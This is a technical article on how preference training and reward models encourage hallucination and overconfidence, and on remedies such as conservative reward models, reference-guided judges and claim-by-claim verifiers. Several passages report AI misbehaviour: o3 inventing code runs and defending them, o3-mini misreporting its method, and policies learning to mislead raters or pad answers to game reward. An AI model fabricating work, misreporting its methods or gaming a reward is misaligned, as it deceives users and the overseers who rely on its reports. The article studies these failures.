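The hedges that people dislike carry some information. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models from 2023 four-option multiple-choice questions. Most of the prompts asked the models to express their certainty or explain their reasoning. Answers with expressions of certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with expressions of doubt. Training that removes the doubtful phrases would give readers less information about which answers are likely to be right, even if the answers themselves stayed the same.

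Using raters with more expertise doesn't solve the problem on its own. *CHATREPORT* (2023), a paper on a tool for analysing companies' sustainability reports, measured how well expert annotators agreed on which answers contained hallucinations. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.54 for answers from ChatGPT but only 0.21 for answers from GPT-4. GPT-4, the stronger model, paraphrased and summarised more, which made its unsupported details harder to identify. In the pairwise loss, low agreement pushes q towards one half, which shrinks the reward gap between a faithful answer and an invented one.

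These mistakes also matter after the ratings are collected, because training rewards the policy for errors that raters fail to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues reported that raters approved more wrong answers after such training than before it. Hosking and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same effect. Llama 2, which had been through RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

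### What reward models prefer

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and added a line to each answer stating its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. In the most controlled version of the test, they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random high number (7 to 10) and the other with a random low one (0 to 3). Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had preferred or rejected the original answer. When the preferred answer had the low number and the rejected answer had the high one, the models picked the rejected answer far more often than they did without confidence numbers.

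One study compared language models before and after RLHF on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Before RLHF, the models' stated confidence was spread across the scale. Afterwards, most of it was near the top.

Newer reward models have the same preference. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right and wrong answers on factual, reasoning and mathematics questions. A good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. They also ranked the right answer above a wrong one less often when the right one was hedged, with accuracy falling by an average of 22.6%.

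This result is worse than the 60% in the bridge example. If a direct wrong answer scores above a hedged wrong one, a policy that guesses earns more reward by leaving out the hedge.

Sharma and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that reward models trained on preferences also often favour an answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. Fein and colleagues repeated the test on their five models, keeping only questions where the reward model scored the right option highest when the user made no suggestion. They then had the user suggest an answer and recorded how often the reward model favoured it.

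| Reward model | Favours user's wrong suggestion | Favours user's right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The first column should be 0%. The models had all ranked these answers correctly before, so the errors in that column don't come from missing knowledge. Reward models also have to score facts they never learned, which is a separate problem.

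### When truth scores higher and fabrication persists

Fabrication doesn't always score highest, even when the scores are biased. In the bridge example, the right year still scores much higher than the wrong one. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that even this may not be enough to prevent fabrication. In their formal model, the policy confuses fluency with accuracy.

The policy in their model has two options, a truthful answer that may be less fluent and a fluent false one. The reward model approves the truthful answer with probability p_T and the false one with probability p_F. A policy that estimated the two separately would tell the truth whenever p_T is larger. Xu and colleagues instead assume that the policy has only one number, θ, for both: it expects approval with probability θ for the fluent falsehood and 1 − θ for the truth. If it gives the false answer a share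 f of the time, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = f · p_F + (1 − f) · (1 − p_T)

and it prefers the false answer when θ is above one half.

Suppose p_T = 0.8 and p_F = 0.6. A policy that always tells the truth gets approval 80% of the time, so θ is 0.2 and it continues telling the truth. A policy that always fabricates gets approval 60% of the time, so θ is 0.6. It therefore estimates that the truth would win approval only 40% of the time, and it keeps fabricating. Both behaviours persist, even though truth is approved more often. With p_T = 0.4 and p_F = 0.3, neither persists, and the policy alternates between them. For truth to be the only outcome that can persist, the reward model has to approve truth more than half the time and fluent falsehoods less than half the time (p_T > 0.5 > p_F).

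Xu and colleagues report the predicted pattern in experiments on six families of language models. Whether it applies to RLHF depends on the assumption that a policy can't learn the two approval rates separately, but there are reasons to doubt it. Under GRPO, when a group contains both a truthful and a false answer, the truthful one tends to receive a higher reward and so becomes more likely. The strict condition also requires a fixed midpoint of 0.5, which the pairwise loss doesn't provide. If p_T and p_F are the shares of head-to-head comparisons won by the truthful and false answers, they add up to 1, and the strict condition reduces to the ordinary one that the truthful answer must win more often.

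A simpler version of the worry holds despite these objections. If a policy almost always fabricates answers to some kind of question, training has few honest answers to reinforce, as happened with Granite on the MATH problems.

### Better comparisons

One remedy is to give raters more time, better tools and clearer instructions. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained and well-motivated raters but did not test them. They did find that instructions change what people reward. Raters who checked a list of errors before giving an overall score penalised almost every kind of error more consistently than raters who only gave a score. A checklist can make raters give more weight to the errors they notice, but neither the checklist nor the instruction to use Google made them good at finding factual errors.

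Another remedy is to add pairs that compare a hedged answer with a wrong one, labelled by people who know the right answer. Suppose ordinary raters prefer the hedged answer 60% of the time, and a developer adds an equal number of similar pairs in which the hedged answer always wins. The hedged answer then wins 80% of the comparisons overall. Under the reward model's loss, this widens the reward gap between the two answers from 0.41 to 1.39 and raises the answering threshold from 16% to about 39%. Raising the threshold to 75% would take almost perfect labels on almost every pair.

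That calculation assumes the reward model can recognise which answers are wrong. If it can't, it may learn from the same pairs to prefer hedges everywhere, even to right answers. Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with length. The oldest reward model they tested favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, chose short wrong answers over long correct ones.

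### Adjusting rewards for confidence

Leng and colleagues tried to correct the reward model's preference for stated confidence without collecting new human labels. Their first method takes existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each answer, and retrains the reward model to score the confident copy higher for preferred answers and lower for rejected ones. For rejected answers, the retrained model scored the low-confidence copy higher, reversing its earlier preference. But the labels still record what people preferred, so if they preferred a persuasive falsehood, this method trains the reward model to score the confident copy of it higher.

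The second method leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores the rest and compares this score r with a running average m of recent scores. With the confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy earns

r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 0.6. A good answer with a score of 1.0 then receives a reward of 1.32 if the policy states 90% confidence and 0.68 if it states 10%. A poor answer with a score of 0.2 receives −0.12 at 90% confidence and 0.52 at 10%. Higher confidence therefore raises the reward for above-average answers and lowers it for below-average ones. But because the adjustment is linear, the policy always maximises its expected reward by stating either the highest or the lowest possible confidence, even when it has a 70% chance of a good answer and should state 70%.

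The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without first reasoning in writing. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUC. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUC is the probability that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one; random confidence scores would give 0.5.

| Test | Ordinary PPO | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
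|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.07 / 0.65 | 0.03 / 0.61 | 0.03 / 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 / 0.58 | 0.12 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.49 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.33 / 0.53 |
| Object counting | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.53 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.88 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.53 |

Both methods lowered the calibration error on every test, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary PPO. The AUC rose on some tests and fell on others, and often stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from lower confidence overall, with little sign that the policy had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the policy got about one answer in ten right and was still overconfident by about 80 percentage points.

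A version for DPO did better. On Mistral 7B, again without written reasoning, it cut the calibration error on TruthfulQA from 0.29 to 0.10 and raised the AUC on all six tests, with the largest gain on SciQ, from 0.58 to 0.72. None of these experiments measured whether the models invented fewer claims, and a model can give a fabricated date a lower confidence score but still state it.

Fein and colleagues' correction requires no retraining. They ran hedged and direct versions of the same answers through each reward model, averaged its internal activations for each version and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents hedging. Removing that component before the model computes its score reduced the penalty for hedges in all five reward models. After the correction, the models still preferred direct answers where they had ranked the right answer above the wrong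 one without hedges, but now preferred hedged answers where they had ranked the two wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

A related correction aimed to make the reward model favour high stated confidence only when the answer was right. Its effect was less predictable. At full strength, it raised the correlation between this preference and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At half strength, the second model's correlation was unchanged. A developer would need to tune the correction for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

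The same technique failed when applied to agreement with the user. Reducing the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions also reduced the reward for agreeing with right ones, or had other drawbacks. This suggests that these reward models don't represent the two kinds of agreement separately enough for such a simple edit to work. Fein and colleagues did not train policies with the corrected reward models, so it is untested whether doing so would make a policy express more doubt or invent less.

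## When the judge does not know the facts either

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a fine-tuned language model and replacing the part that picks the next token with one that outputs a single number, so the reward model has the same gaps in knowledge as the original. It has to score the claim that a village baker was born in March even if it has no information about the baker. Correcting its preference for confident or agreeable answers doesn't supply the missing fact.

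### What the reward model falls back on

Kang and colleagues proposed that a reward model scores unfamiliar claims the way unfamiliar examples were scored in its training data. It learns the one score that works best on average across all unfamiliar examples, just as the model in their abstention experiment learned one response for them.

A little algebra gives this fallback score in a simple case. Suppose the training labels are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a share s of the unfamiliar answers are correct. If the reward model predicts the same probability v for all of them, its average loss is

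−s · ln(v) − (1 − s) · ln(1 − v)

This is lowest at v = s. The reward model therefore scores an unfamiliar answer by how often unfamiliar answers were correct in its training data, whether or not this particular answer is correct.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea with Llama 2 7B on the same exam and trivia questions as before. They trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct, using two versions of the training data. In both versions, half the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version and all wrong in the other. As the test questions became less familiar, reward models trained on the all-correct version gave both right and wrong answers scores closer to 1, while those trained on the all-wrong version gave them scores closer to 0.

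Real training data is rarely so one-sided, but the mix still affects what the policy learns. Take a reward of +2 for each correct fact in a long answer and −3 for each wrong one, the values that Kang and colleagues used for longer texts. An unfamiliar claim then gets an average fallback score of

2s − 3(1 − s) = 5s − 3

If 80% of the unfamiliar claims in the judge's training data were true, each unfamiliar claim earns the policy 1 point, so the policy gains by adding more of them, invented or not. If only 30% were true, each one loses the policy 1.5 points, and it does better to leave them out. The break-even point is 60%. That is also the answering threshold for these rewards when leaving a claim out scores 0, but here it applies to the share of unfamiliar claims that were true in the judge's training data, not to the policy's own chance of being right.

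### Why a low score does less harm than a high one

If two answers are identical except that one includes an additional false fact, an accurate reward model scores the shorter one higher. A reward model that mistakes the false fact for a true one scores the longer answer higher, and training then makes similar fabrications more likely. The opposite mistake, treating a true fact as false, teaches the policy to leave out something true, so the reader loses some information but isn't misled.

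Kang and colleagues therefore argued that overestimated rewards do more harm than underestimated ones. They pointed to earlier work on reinforcement learning in simulated environments, where overestimates are a common cause of failure.

A reward model trained on a ready-made dataset is at risk of overestimating. Some of the highly rated answers in the dataset will contain facts that the reward model can't verify, and from these it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues proposed training a "conservative" reward model instead, in four steps:

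1. Fine-tune the base model to do the task, or show it a few examples in the prompt.
2. Have it write answers to a large set of task prompts.
3. Label those answers with accurate rewards.
4. Train the reward model on the labelled answers, starting from the same base model.

The recipe relies on the base model and the reward model having the same gaps in knowledge. Where the base model knows little, most of what it writes is wrong, so the training examples that are unfamiliar to the reward model mostly get low labels. The reward model then gives unfamiliar examples a low score by default.

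Kang and colleagues tried this on biographies and on plot summaries of books and films. The labels came from FActScore, which automatically counts the true and false facts in a text using retrieved documents. FActScore was too slow and expensive to score every answer during reinforcement learning, but training a reward model takes far fewer labels. The standard reward model learned from GPT-3.5's answers, and the conservative one from Llama 2 7B's answers to the same prompts. They then used each reward model to train a Llama 2 7B policy with PPO, starting from the same supervised model. The table gives the average share of facts that were true.

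| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Unlike the conservative reward model, the standard one greatly overestimated rewards on unfamiliar topics. The two policies stated about the same number of true facts, so the gain came from leaving out false ones. Based on the shares of true and false facts, the number of false facts per 100 true ones in plots fell from roughly 85 to 25.

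For example, the supervised model described *Sam and Friends*, an early American television show with puppets, as being about a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model described it as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

These are large gains from changing only the reward model's training data, but lower fallback scores may not explain all of them. Llama 2's answers probably resemble the policy's writing more than GPT-3.5's do, so the conservative reward model was also trained on text closer to what it later scored. The experiment covered one small model from 2023 and two narrow tasks. FActScore both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a policy that learned to exploit the tool's errors would have appeared to improve. Even by this measure, more than a third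 of the facts in the biographies were false.

The recipe could also backfire when the policy has learned more facts than the reward model, which might happen if a developer reused an old reward model for a new policy. A low fallback score would then penalise the policy for obscure facts it got right.

### Prompted judges on questions they can't answer

A prompted judge is often a larger model than the policy, so it may have fewer gaps in its knowledge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how well such judges do on questions where they still have gaps. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the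 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers that received no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer itself. The judges marked answers correct or incorrect with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written one. The table shows their agreement with the annotators, again as Cohen's kappa.

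| Judge | Judge had answered correctly, no reference | Same, human reference | Judge had answered wrongly, no reference | Same, own answer as reference | Same, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

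Without a reference answer, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. Writing their own answer first did not reliably help, and could make them worse. When GPT-4o had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to such questions, using its own answer as the reference lowered its agreement from 0.30 to 0.16.

Agreement on these questions rose sharply once the judges had a human-written answer, so the main problem was the missing answer rather than the difficulty of marking. The rise probably overstates how much the judges improved, because part of the agreement comes from the annotators having the same reference and instructions to grade strictly by it. Even so, having a reference made more difference than the size of the judge. Across all questions, agreement was 0.63 for Qwen 2.5 7B with human references and 0.47 for GPT-4o without them.

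The judges also passed wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, especially when they had no reference answer or used one they had written. In training, this would produce the overestimates that Kang and colleagues warned about, particularly if the same model served as both policy and judge. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) also reports over-generous marking, in experiments covering three languages. The experiments tested what the judges knew about the task and the effect of adding a reference answer and moving it within the prompt.

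Trained reward models did no better. Krumdick and colleagues had each of the five that scored highest on RewardBench choose between a right and a wrong answer without seeing a reference answer. Their kappas ranged from 0.24 to 0.44, which corresponds to choosing correctly in roughly 62% to 72% of pairs. METEOR, a much older and simpler measure of word overlap with the reference answer, scored 0.28, higher than one of the five.

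These judges all date from around 2024. Newer judges can answer more of the questions, but so can newer policies. A penalty for fabrication matters most on questions that are hard for the policy, and those will tend to be hard for a judge with similar knowledge too.

### Giving the judge the facts

A reference answer helps only if it is right. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across all five judges. Agreement was 0.69 when the judges had human-written references, 0.61 when they had GPT-4o's answers that people had confirmed were correct, 0.46 when they had no reference, and 0.21 when they had human-written answers that the researchers had edited to be wrong. A developer can therefore save effort by having a model write the references, but someone has to check them. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's references, and 15 of the 40 that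 Krumdick and colleagues reviewed had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

Judges don't always follow the reference either. One edited reference answer swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and still marked a correct answer as correct. That was useful here, but a judge that can overrule a false reference might also overrule a true one when the judge has the facts wrong.

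*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already found that a model given a reference answer could judge accurately even when its own answer to the question was wrong. It also found that judges can be too literal. Human annotators accepted "one small step for man" as Neil Armstrong's words on the moon, but the judges rejected it because the reference had "one small step for a man".

Developers can also give reference material to a trained reward model. Sun, Shen and colleagues did this for LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023). They spent $3,000 collecting 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers, and told them to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and consider helpfulness only in a tie. But the reward model started from the same supervised model as the policy, and in early trials it sometimes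 missed objects or details that the policy had invented.

Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model text that people had written about each image, usually five captions but for some questions three explanations of the right answer. The reward model received this text both while learning from the comparisons and while scoring the policy, which saw only the image and the question. If an answer describes a dog on the sofa and all five captions mention an empty room, the reward model can use the captions to justify a low score even if it can't interpret the image. The method also penalised answers that contradicted a known yes-or-no or multiple-choice answer, and it penalised length because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

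The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter policy. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality relative to GPT-4. MMHal-Bench tests for hallucination with 96 questions, chosen because an earlier LLaVA model had hallucinated on them. GPT-4 graded the MMHal-Bench answers from 0 to 6, comparing each with a human-written answer.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 81.0 | 1.3 |
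| Supervised training on better data | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, then ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, then factually augmented RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF improved the general score by 7 points but did not change the hallucination score. According to Sun and colleagues, the policy had learned to get higher rewards by writing longer answers. The augmented version improved the hallucination score, but by only 0.3 points on a small test. The paper's abstract reports a 60% improvement over other models on MMHal-Bench, but most of the gain over the original LLaVA came from better supervised data, before any reinforcement learning.

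It is also unclear how much the captions contributed, because Sun and colleagues introduced the extra penalties at the same time. They acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, so the length penalty alone might have raised the score. The method can also miss an invented detail, as it did in one answer they present as an improvement. The reference answer used a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" sign to identify the place in the photograph as an airport in Houston. The trained model named a particular Houston airport and said that the sign gave the airport's name.

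Later tests found that many image judges were still poor at spotting hallucinations without such help. *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)* (2025) reports results on VL-RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers about an image. On the hallucination questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 72.5% of the time and GPT-4o 67.6%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, scored 20.1%, far below the 50% expected from random choices. CAREVL used image captions and text-only language models to prepare better training data for the small model, which raised its accuracy to 67.9%. That change is much larger than the one Sun and colleagues saw in their policy, but it is a change in the judge's accuracy. The improved judge still picks the wrong answer in about a third of these pairs, so it would reward many fabricated facts.

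Captions and reference answers cover only what somebody thought to write down. Five captions of an image may leave out the clock on the wall, and the reward model then has to rely on its own vision or a default score. For long answers, developers can look up evidence for each claim separately.

### Claims about what the model did

Chatbots sometimes claim to have run a piece of code or checked a calculation twice. These claims can be made up, just as a birthday can, but a judge can't verify them with a caption or an encyclopedia.

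The best-known case concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published that month by the non-profit research lab Transluce, found that an early version often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, o3 often defended them with further invented details. Transluce found similar behaviour in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, and less of it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

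Transluce suggested several explanations, most of which involve the reward. Human raters and reward models may favour a convincing account of work that they can't check. Much of the training for reasoning models also rewards correct final answers, which favours guessing over admitting failure. Simulating a code run in words might even help a model reach the right answer on some training problems, and the habit could then carry over to conversations.

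Another of Transluce's explanations is that OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, can no longer see that reasoning when the user sends the next message. If the user then asks "How did you get that?", the honest reply would be that the model no longer has the reasoning. If training seldom rewarded such a reply, the model is likely to make up a plausible story.

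These remain hypotheses, because Transluce had no access to OpenAI's training process. *OpenAI's o3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, gives over-optimisation, meaning training too hard on an imperfect reward, as a related explanation for the model's odd behaviour. It links this to o3's new training on using tools to find and process information, whereas earlier reasoning models had trained mainly on getting mathematics and code right. A model that has learned to solve problems with a code tool might continue to describe using one when it has none. This would fit Transluce's observations of o3, but it can't fully explain such claims if earlier models also made them.

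Halstead and Westover worked through the incentive for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, to misreport how it reached an answer. Suppose a user asks for a particular method, such as trying every possible factor of a number, and the model takes a shortcut. A reward model that sees only the final output can't detect the shortcut. Other things being equal, it would give its highest score to an answer that falsely claims to have followed the method.

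The false claim is risky, though, because the reward model would probably penalise a wrong answer less if the policy had admitted that it hadn't tried all the factors. The claim therefore helps the policy only when the shortcut gives the same result as the full method. In Halstead and Westover's test, adding a comment that the number was prime made o3-mini more likely to misreport its reasoning, seemingly because it was then more confident of the result. The penalty for wrong answers thus discourages false reports about method mainly when the policy is unsure of its answer.

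In many such cases, a record does exist. The developer's system logs every tool call, and during training the developer also has the model's written reasoning. A judge that reads the log can check a claim such as "I ran this code" and mark it false if no run appears. A reward model that sees only the prompt and the answer can only assess how believable the claim sounds.

OpenAI has also tried asking the model itself. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news report on the work, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken the rules. The report gives these shares across five tests for hallucination:

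| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated** | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| **Did not hallucinate** | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The shares add up to about 95%, so rates drawn from them are approximate. The model confessed to roughly 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. About 78% of its confessions were correct. A confession would therefore be a useful warning to a reader or a judge, but it doesn't remove the invented claim from the answer, and the model still hallucinated in around 42% of cases.

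The researchers also point out that a model can't confess to errors it doesn't recognise. A model with no code tool has evidence in the conversation that it didn't run any code. If it has learned the wrong birthday for the baker, it has no such evidence, and a judge that also lacks the correct date won't catch the mistake.

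## Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography can contain thirty claims, some right and some invented. A single judgment of the whole text doesn't identify which claims the policy should leave out. Verifiers for long answers therefore usually split the text into claims, look for evidence on each one and combine the results into a score.

### From a biography to a score

Suppose a user asks about a village baker and the policy answers: "Ada Brenn was born in Holm in March 1921. She opened a bakery there in 1946 and won a national bread prize in 1958. Everyone loved her rye loaf." A language model lists the claims. A search finds one useful document, an obituary in a local newspaper, and a language model compares each claim with it.

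| Claim | Evidence in the obituary | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Brenn was born in Holm | Born in Holm | Supported |
| She was born in March 1921 | Born in October 1921 | Contradicted |
| She opened a bakery in Holm | Opened the village bakery | Supported |
| She opened it in 1946 | Opened in 1946 | Supported |
| She won a national bread prize in 1958 | None | No evidence |

Three of the five claims are supported, so the claim precision is 0.6. Many methods treat a claim without evidence the same as a contradicted claim, even though the prize may be real and the obituary may have left it out.

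How the model splits the text into claims also affects the score. If it lists the month and year of birth separately, the year counts as correct and precision rises to 4/6, or 0.67. If it merges the two claims about the bakery, precision falls to 2/4, or 0.5.

The three best-known tools differ in which claims they check and where they look for evidence. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) lists every small fact and checks it against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia has no article on Ada Brenn, FActScore will find almost nothing to support her biography. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops claims irrelevant to the question and searches Google for evidence on the rest. VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) also searches Google but extracts only claims that evidence could settle, so it would skip the claim about the rye loaf.

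Precision doesn't show whether an answer is complete. VeriScore measures completeness by dividing the number of supported claims by the median number of claims in answers to the same set of questions. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) considered this median too arbitrary and counted the supported claims instead.

### Ranking answers into pairs

The scores can replace human comparisons. In FactTune, Tian and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each question, ranked them by FActScore and used DPO to raise the probability of the more accurate ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in medical answers than Llama 2's chat model of the same size.

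Lin and colleagues (2024), who developed a similar method called FLAME, found that the ordinary reward for helpfulness reduced accuracy because it was higher for longer, more detailed answers, which contained more false claims. Human raters often favour length too. They therefore added pairs of answers ranked by accuracy for prompts that ask for facts. The resulting model was more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way and followed instructions about as well.

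A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, with a prompted judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10. The share of incorrect claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.

If answers are ranked by accuracy, DPO can train the model to favour short ones, because accurate answers leave out false statements and so tend to be shorter. To prevent this, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues paired answers only if their lengths differed by no more than 10% and their precision differed by more than 0.1. Supervised training followed by DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's average precision on six benchmarks from 45.0% to 67.8%. But GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the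 time.

The pairs also come from the model before DPO, so they may not cover new errors it makes as training changes it. The preferred answer may still contain many false claims, and DPO makes the whole answer more likely, including those claims.

### Rewarding the share of supported claims

The alternative is to score new answers while the policy writes them. This needs a fast verifier, and the original version of VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by checking many claims in parallel. They then used GRPO with the reward

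S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · B

where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. B is 1 if a prompted judge prefers the answer to the starting model's own answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count.

The extra 1 in the first term prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also gives longer answers a small advantage. With 8 of 10 claims supported, the first term is 8/11, or 0.73. With 16 of 20 supported, it is 16/21, or 0.76, even though precision is the same.

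More important is when a single extra claim pays. If the claim has a chance q of being supported, it raises the expected value of the first term when

(S + q) / (T + 2) > S / (T + 1)

which simplifies to

q > S / (T + 1)

The threshold for the next claim is therefore the score the answer already has. With 8 of 10 claims supported, the policy gains by adding a claim only if the claim's chance of support is above 73%. With 2 of 6 supported, the threshold is 29%. The threshold falls as the policy's accuracy on a topic falls, so the reward discourages guessing least where the policy is most likely to invent facts. The detail term lowers the threshold further. With λ at 0.1, the threshold for the answer with 8 of 10 supported claims falls from 73% to about 65%.

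Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried several combinations of weights. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
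| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, because the policy had added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

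The relevance term largely fixed this. The paper's main results, a 23.1-point gain in precision and 23% more supported claims, come from the version without the detail term (λ = 0). With λ at 0.1, precision was almost the same, but the answers were longer and each contained 17.0 unsupported (false or unproven) claims instead of 10.8.

Even the main version left more than half the claims in biographies unsupported. Its gains also depend on VeriScore, which supplied both the training reward and the final scores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different language models inside the two versions of VeriScore, so the policy is less likely to have merely learned one model's quirks. They did not have people check the answers, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

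### Padding and weighted penalties

A true but trivial statement will almost certainly count as supported, so adding one nearly always raises precision, the share of claims that are supported. If the policy adds ten statements such as "Bread contains flour" to Ada Brenn's biography, precision rises from 3/5 (0.60) to 13/15 (0.87), even though the wrong birth month and the unproven prize are still there.

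The reward that Li and Ng used to train reasoning has a similar weakness. It adds the final answer's score to the average score of the reasoning sentences. One false sentence lowers that average by 0.25 when it appears with three neutral sentences, but by only 0.05 when it appears with nineteen, so the policy can reduce the penalty by adding neutral sentences such as "Wait".

One defence is a length penalty, which *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines with a reward model for general quality and a list of facts prepared before training. But length penalties also discourage useful detail.

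*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, describes a more elaborate defence. Its developers had trained an earlier model to satisfy lists of medical criteria. Once that model met the common criteria, it chased extra points by adding rarer clinical details, which increased the risk of hallucination. Simply subtracting the share of false claims would have invited padding, or else pushed the model towards short, overcautious answers. They calculated the reward for the new model in four steps:

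1. A small model lists the claims, and a search agent marks each one supported, refuted or uncertain.
2. The system groups claims with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group, so repeating a true claim in other words doesn't help.
3. Each remaining claim gets a weight, which is its highest similarity in meaning to any sentence in the answer. The penalty h is the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain.
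4. The policy earns t − g · h, where t is its score on the medical criteria, from 0 to 1, and g is a gate that depends on t.

The gate is

g = σ( 50 · (t − 0.85) )

It is about 0.01 when t is 0.75, exactly 0.5 when t is 0.85 and about 0.99 when t is 0.95. Weak answers therefore receive almost no penalty for false claims, so the policy learns to give good answers before it has to make them accurate.

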